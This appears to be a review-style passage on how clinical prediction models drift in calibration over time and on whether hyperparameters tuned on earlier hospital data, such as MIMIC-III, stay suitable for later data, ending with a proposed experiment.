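Davis and colleagues described the pattern of stable ranking and drifting probabilities well before these studies, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals nationwide, and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

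All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 according to Van Calster and colleagues, but they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. Over the same years, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If that had been the only change, a predicted risk of 10% should have fallen to about 8.1% by the end.

The regression models overpredicted kidney injury more over time, while the random forest and neural network continued to overpredict it only slightly. Davis and colleagues found that these differences coincided with changes in how the inputs related to kidney injury (concept drift).

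Davis's doctoral thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), extended the comparison to death within 30 days of admission. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so part of machine learning's advantage came from comparing it with regressions that lacked such a penalty. In Boulanger's test, machine learning had no advantage, since the frozen logistic regression was better calibrated than the frozen system of three models.

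The predictions of EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of death in the hospital after heart surgery, were further off. Van Calster and colleagues report that, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

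The predicted and actual rates moved in opposite directions. One suggested reason is that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. Patients were getting sicker as measured by the model's inputs, but a patient with the same inputs faced less risk than before. A single correction made in 2001 would have been badly out of date by 2011.

Boston's cardiac patients had more bad outcomes in the later period, while the veterans had fewer, so a hospital can't assume whether its model will overestimate or underestimate risk. Updates on a fixed schedule may also come too late, and Davis and colleagues recommend updating in response to periods of rapid drift, not only every year or two. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that calibration worsened earlier and more than AUROC. Rising rates of missing data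 and delays in the data feed often came before these declines, so they are useful warnings.

### Two German hospitals before and during the pandemic

The pandemic disrupted prediction models more than ordinary drift did. Most of the harmful shifts that Ji and colleagues found occurred in 2020, and at least one hospital had to switch off a sepsis alarm after its alert rate more than doubled. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) cited that case in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* and looked for similar problems at two German hospitals.

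At a community hospital in Nürtingen, the researchers trained models on patients from 2009–2017 and tested them on patients from 2018–2021. At a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, they trained on patients from 2017–2018 and tested on patients from 2019–2021. They built separate models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at each hospital. They used Platt scaling, partly because it suits small datasets, and fitted it on patients from the training years.

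None of the AUROCs changed significantly from year to year at either hospital. Alerts were another matter, as the sepsis model in Nürtingen shows.

| Sepsis in Nürtingen | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged almost 50% more patients. At most 14% of the flagged patients had sepsis in 2018, and at most 10% in 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that there was no surge of alerts during the pandemic, and the rise did begin before it. They link the rise to patient records that held more observations each year. Stays were also getting longer, which gave the predicted risk more chances to cross the threshold, and an alert at any point in the stay counts. In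 Bad Oeynhausen, where records also grew, the share of patients with a sepsis alert stayed between 12% and 13%.

The high AUROCs warrant some caution because the researchers scored each model at the end of the stay, using everything in the record by then. They did this because diagnosis codes don't record when sepsis or delirium began. A model could get worse at predicting these conditions early and still score well.

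In Nürtingen, the sepsis and delirium models became less accurate at higher predicted risks, while the kidney injury model stayed well calibrated. In Bad Oeynhausen, only the sepsis model's calibration shifted, and only slightly. Kidney injury is much more common than sepsis or delirium, so the researchers checked whether this explained the model's stability. They reduced the size of the kidney injury dataset and, separately, lowered the rate of kidney injury to that of delirium. Neither change produced a calibration shift.

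They also compared each model's *net benefit*, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, from year to year and found no significant change. They had first adjusted the data so that each outcome was equally common in every year. This adjustment makes the years easier to compare, but it removes the effect of any change in the outcome rate, and such changes drove much of the drift among the veterans.

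Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the calibration shifts. Their kidney injury label uses laboratory criteria, while the sepsis and delirium labels come from the hospital's discharge diagnosis codes. Recorded delirium had already risen in Bad Oeynhausen as staff made more effort to recognize it, so the researchers dropped that hospital's data from before 2017. If coders start to record more delirium, recalibration raises every patient's predicted risk, just as it would if delirium had become more common.

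## Reusing hyperparameters on a later release

A hospital that retrains its model on newer patients also has to choose the model's *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate, the depth of a decision tree or the penalty on large weights. Training doesn't adjust them, so researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on held-out validation patients. *Hyperparameter transfer* means reusing settings chosen on one dataset when training on another, which avoids a new search.

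No published study seems to have compared a model retrained on MIMIC-IV using hyperparameters chosen on MIMIC-III with one tuned on MIMIC-IV. The evidence below is indirect and comes from transfer between tasks, label sets and hospital units, and from process records outside intensive care.

### Weights, settings and the search

Suppose a hospital tried five penalties on its 2008–2012 patients and found that 0.1 worked best. Years later it has three options:

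| What the hospital keeps | What it redoes on new patients |
|---|---|
| The fitted weights | Nothing, or only recalibration |
| The penalty of 0.1 | The weights |
| The procedure of trying five penalties | The penalty and the weights |

Studies of transfer often reuse both weights and hyperparameters, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. Wamba Momo, Moorosi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the weights separately in *Length of Stay prediction for Hospital Management using Domain Adaptation*. They trained a small LSTM for each type of ICU, starting from the weights of another unit's network and reusing all its hyperparameters except the batch size. In eICU, they compared these networks with ones that had the same hyperparameters but random starting weights. The transferred weights sped up training and improved accuracy, so the gain did not come from the hyperparameters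 alone.

Separate hyperparameter searches for each MIMIC-IV ICU produced quite different settings. The selected network had 8 hidden units for a neurosurgical ICU with 1,646 stays and 64 for a cardiac vascular ICU with 11,070 stays. Learning rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.01 across the ICUs. All these patients came from one hospital over the same years, so the best settings can differ a lot between ICUs without any change over time.

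### Why the best setting can change

Many hyperparameters control *regularization*, which keeps a model from memorizing its training patients. The right amount depends on how many patients there are. In the simplest case, a model estimates one weight $w$ from $n$ measurements $x_i$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large values:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-w)^2 + \lambda w^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{\bar{x}}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{best}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\theta^2}$$

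Here $\bar{x}$ is the average measurement, $\theta$ is the true weight and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single measurement. If the best penalty is 0.1 with 1,000 patients, it is 0.025 with 4,000. Keeping 0.1 with 4,000 patients would shrink the weight by 9% instead of 2.4%.

Some programs sum the errors instead of averaging them, so the best penalty is $\sigma^2/\theta^2$ regardless of the number of patients. The same penalty could therefore suit a larger release in a program that sums the errors but be far too strong in one that averages them.

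The outcome rate can also change what a setting does. XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, has a setting that stops trees from splitting off very small groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, XGBoost adds up $p(1-p)$ over the patients in a group, where $p$ is each patient's current predicted risk, and requires the total to reach a minimum. If every patient's predicted risk starts at the average and the minimum is 5, a group needs at least 45 patients when 13% die and at least 89 when 6% die.

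The best hyperparameters can also depend on how much data is missing. Suppose each tree uses a random 20 of 100 columns. If only 10 of the 100 contain much data, a tree gets two of those on average. If 50 do in a later release, it gets ten on average, and a smaller random selection might work better.

An outdated penalty may harm calibration more than ranking. In a model with a single input, shrinking the weight too far makes the predicted risks too moderate but doesn't change the AUROC.

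### Settings carried between tasks in MIMIC-IV

*Consolidated Learning* (Woźnica, Trafas and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on hyperparameter transfer within MIMIC. It proposes that a team building many models on similar data begin each search by trying the settings that worked on its earlier tasks.

Researchers built metaMIMIC, a collection of 12 prediction tasks, from the first admissions of 34,925 MIMIC-IV patients. Each task uses 172 variables to predict whether a patient has a diagnosis in a particular group. The groups range in frequency from alcohol dependence (7.7% of patients) to hypertensive diseases (59.8%). The researchers drew 1,000 random combinations of values for eight XGBoost hyperparameters and measured the AUROC of each combination on every task.

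For a new task, the settings to try were put in order using only results from the other diagnoses. One method sorts the settings by their average rank. A setting that came 1st, 9th and 2nd on three earlier tasks has an average rank of 4, so it goes below one that came 3rd every time. Another method builds the list one setting at a time, adding whichever most improves the best result so far across the earlier tasks.

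The first setting on the list usually scored close to the best of all 1,000. Bayesian optimization, a standard search that uses earlier trials to choose the next one, needed about 30 trials to do as well. With more trials, it found slightly better settings outside the list, so transfer mainly made the search faster.

Woźnica and colleagues also made lists from 22 unrelated datasets in OpenML, a public repository. These did almost as well, with AUROCs typically within a few thousandths of those from the MIMIC lists. Some XGBoost settings seem to work well on many kinds of data.

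The ranking of the 1,000 settings was similar across diagnoses, with an average rank correlation of 0.885. The correlation was 0.849 when the tasks used separate halves of the patients, compared with 0.165 between the unrelated datasets. Some of the agreement probably comes from settings that perform badly across diagnoses, since the number of trees ranged from 1 to 1,000.

Woźnica and colleagues mention updating a model for a later period as one use of their method, but they split the patients at random. Both halves contain patients from all the years, so the 0.849 measures agreement between samples of patients, not between periods.

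### A case where reused settings failed

Reusing hyperparameters worked badly for CAML, a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. CAML applies filters that each cover a few words of the text, then uses attention to give more weight to the passages most relevant to each code. Mullenbach and colleagues, who published the model in 2018, tuned it on the full set of 8,922 codes and reused those hyperparameters on a version of the task with only the 50 most common codes.

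Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter Selection*, tuned the model for the 50 codes. They tried 120 combinations of the number of filters, their width and the dropout rate, which is the share of the network's signals switched off at random during training. They did the same for a simpler version without attention. The scores are F1 averaged over the 50 codes, and the tuned scores are also averaged over three random seeds.

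| Model | Settings from the full task | Settings tuned for 50 codes |
|---|---|---|
| With attention (CAML) | 0.532 | 0.635 |
| Without attention | 0.576 | 0.606 |

Separate tuning raised CAML's score by 0.103 and reversed the ranking of the two models. CAML's score varied only from 0.631 to 0.640 between seeds, so the choice of seed can't explain the gain. Mullenbach and colleagues had suspected that CAML's wide filters suited larger datasets and that tuning would help.

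Many later papers copied the untuned scores as their baseline and reported improvements over them. Liu and colleagues found that most of these newer models did no better than the tuned CAML. Uneven tuning could also distort a study of drift. If a researcher tunes the old model carefully but trains the new one with the old settings, the new model may do worse than it should, and the old model will appear to have lost little performance over time.

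Both versions use MIMIC-III, so the time period did not change. The number of codes fell by more than 99%, a much larger change than most hospitals would see between releases.

### Tuned and fixed settings on later patients

For gradient boosting on ordinary ICU measurements, tuning may hardly matter. Uddin and colleagues, who tested mortality models on later MIMIC-IV year groups, used a learning rate of 0.05, 31 leaves per tree and a penalty of 1.0, without tuning any of them. They also trained a version with settings chosen on validation patients. The AUROCs were:

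| Test patients | Fixed settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 2020–2022 | 0.903 | 0.902 |

If tuning makes so little difference, reusing old settings is unlikely to reduce performance much. But this comparison doesn't test old settings against new ones, because the tuning used only patients from 2008–2016. The two versions also had somewhat different inputs, since the fixed one used only variables found in both MIMIC-IV and eICU.

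A recent neural network did end up with different settings on the two releases. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction*, introduced HealthPoint, which combines measurements, notes and, in MIMIC-IV, chest X-rays. Besides predicting death, the network learns to match different kinds of data from the same patient and to reconstruct missing ones. Two weights set how much these extra goals count:

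$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda_a \times \text{matching loss} + \lambda_r \times \text{reconstruction loss}$$

Hyperparameter search gave $\lambda_a = 0.002$ and $\lambda_r = 10$ on MIMIC-III, but $\lambda_a = 0.0001$ and $\lambda_r = 5$ on MIMIC-IV. The matching weight, $\lambda_a$, is 20 times smaller on the newer release.

The difference in performance was much smaller. With MIMIC-III's reconstruction weight of 10, the AUROC on MIMIC-IV would have been 0.979 instead of 0.980. The researchers didn't try a matching weight of 0.002 on MIMIC-IV, but 0.001 also gave 0.979. These checks changed one weight at a time, so they don't show the effect of reusing both. The MIMIC-IV task is also unusually easy because the model predicts death at the time of discharge, so any setting can make little difference.

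The change in weights can't be attributed to time, because the two versions had different inputs, batch sizes and numbers of training rounds. Within MIMIC-III alone, the chosen matching weight rose from 0.002 to 0.02 when the researchers removed more of the notes or measurements.

### Old settings in time-ordered hospital records

The design closest to the missing MIMIC study comes from research on predicting how a process will unfold from its event records. *How do I update my model?* (Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2022) compared a frozen random forest with two retrained ones, one with the old hyperparameters and one with newly tuned hyperparameters.

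One of their datasets covers 1,140 cancer patients at a Dutch academic hospital, ordered by when treatment began. The researchers chose the old hyperparameters using either the first 10% or the first 40% of patients, then retrained on the first 80% and tested on the last 20%. The models predict which tests a patient has, such as whether one tumour marker test follows another. All figures are AUROCs.

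| Outcome | Old settings from | Frozen | Retrained, old settings | Retrained, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second marker test follows the first | First 10% | 0.673 | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| | First 40% | 0.781 | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| No biopsy examination before a marker test | First 10% | 0.745 | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| | First 40% | 0.811 | 0.909 | 0.964 |
| Examination of a large tissue sample | First 10% | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
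| | First 40% | 0.894 | 0.918 | 0.921 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional patients. With hyperparameters from the first 10%, retraining with the additional patients alone raised the AUROC by an average of 0.142, and choosing new hyperparameters added another 0.039. With hyperparameters from the first 40%, the gains were 0.092 and 0.014. The test set has only 228 patients, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

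Across all 12 outcomes in the study, which also cover loans, building permits and farm payments, new settings raised the AUROC by about 0.02 on average. Much of that gain comes from a single artificial loan dataset, where a forest retrained with settings from the first 40% of the data scored 0.698, compared with 0.805 for the frozen forest. Even older settings, from the first 10%, gave 0.856, so the age of the settings can't explain the low score, though an unlucky hyperparameter search could.

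The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of time from that of sample size. At the Dutch hospital, the old settings came from 114 or 456 patients and the new ones from 912. The best settings can change with sample size even if medicine hasn't changed. New searches were also slow, with full retraining taking hours and in some cases days.

### Choosing settings in order of time

*AutoPrognosis 2.0*, a tool that builds medical prediction models automatically, repeats the hyperparameter search on new data because the best configuration may have changed. But if the validation patients are a random sample from all the training years, the search may still select settings that do badly on future patients.

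In *HyperTime*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed a hyperparameter search that uses separate validation sets from successive periods. It finds the settings whose average error is within 1% of the best, then picks the one with the lowest error in its worst period.

For example, one hyperparameter setting might have errors of 0.200, 0.200 and 0.260 in three periods, and another 0.220, 0.220 and 0.225. Their averages, 0.2200 and 0.2217, differ by less than 1%, so HyperTime would pick the second setting because its worst error is lower. GroupDRO applies a similar worst-case idea to a model's weights, but it doesn't prioritize the average error.

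The researchers tested gradient boosting on ship power, city temperatures and electricity data. Three ordinary search methods all did worse than the program's default settings on two of the three datasets. On ship power, the average error was 1,240 with the defaults, between 1,476 and 1,967 with the ordinary searches, and 1,109 with HyperTime. The electricity results are less convincing because the differences between methods were much smaller than the variation between runs.

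None of these datasets is clinical, but the method would suit MIMIC-IV well because each year group could serve as a validation set. MIMIC-III's public files can be split into only two periods, CareVue and MetaVision, and hyperparameters chosen across them might mainly reflect the change of record system.

### An experiment to isolate the effect of time

A direct test should use the same task, variables and number of patients in both periods. Pike's two groups, MetaVision patients from MIMIC-III and later patients from MIMIC-IV, are large enough and share a bedside system. After removing anyone who might appear in both releases, researchers could take these steps:

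1. Draw 6,000 patients from MIMIC-III (group A) and three separate groups of 6,000 from MIMIC-IV (groups B, C and T).
2. Try the same list of settings on A and on B, and keep the best from each.
3. Train two models on C, one with A's settings and one with B's.
4. Test both models on T.
5. Repeat everything with new draws of patients and new random seeds.

The effect of the settings' age is the average over all repeats of

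$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_T(\text{trained on C, settings from B}) - \text{AUROC}_T(\text{trained on C, settings from A})$$

Group B needs to be separate from C. If researchers chose the new settings on C, those settings would suit the particular patients in the training set, an advantage unrelated to time. In this design, both sets of settings come from 6,000 patients who are not used to train or test the final models.

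Repeating the experiment matters because a search can pick a poor setting by chance, as may have happened with the loan data. But the repeats wouldn't be fully independent, because each sample of 6,000 would include most of Pike's 7,762 older patients.

The researchers should also record log loss and the calibration slope. Running the test with logistic regression, gradient boosting and a neural network would show whether reusing old hyperparameters affects some models more than others.

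A second version could leave A at 6,000 but use much larger groups from MIMIC-IV to choose the new settings and train both models. This would no longer isolate the effect of time, but it would show what a hospital loses by keeping its old settings after its records have grown.
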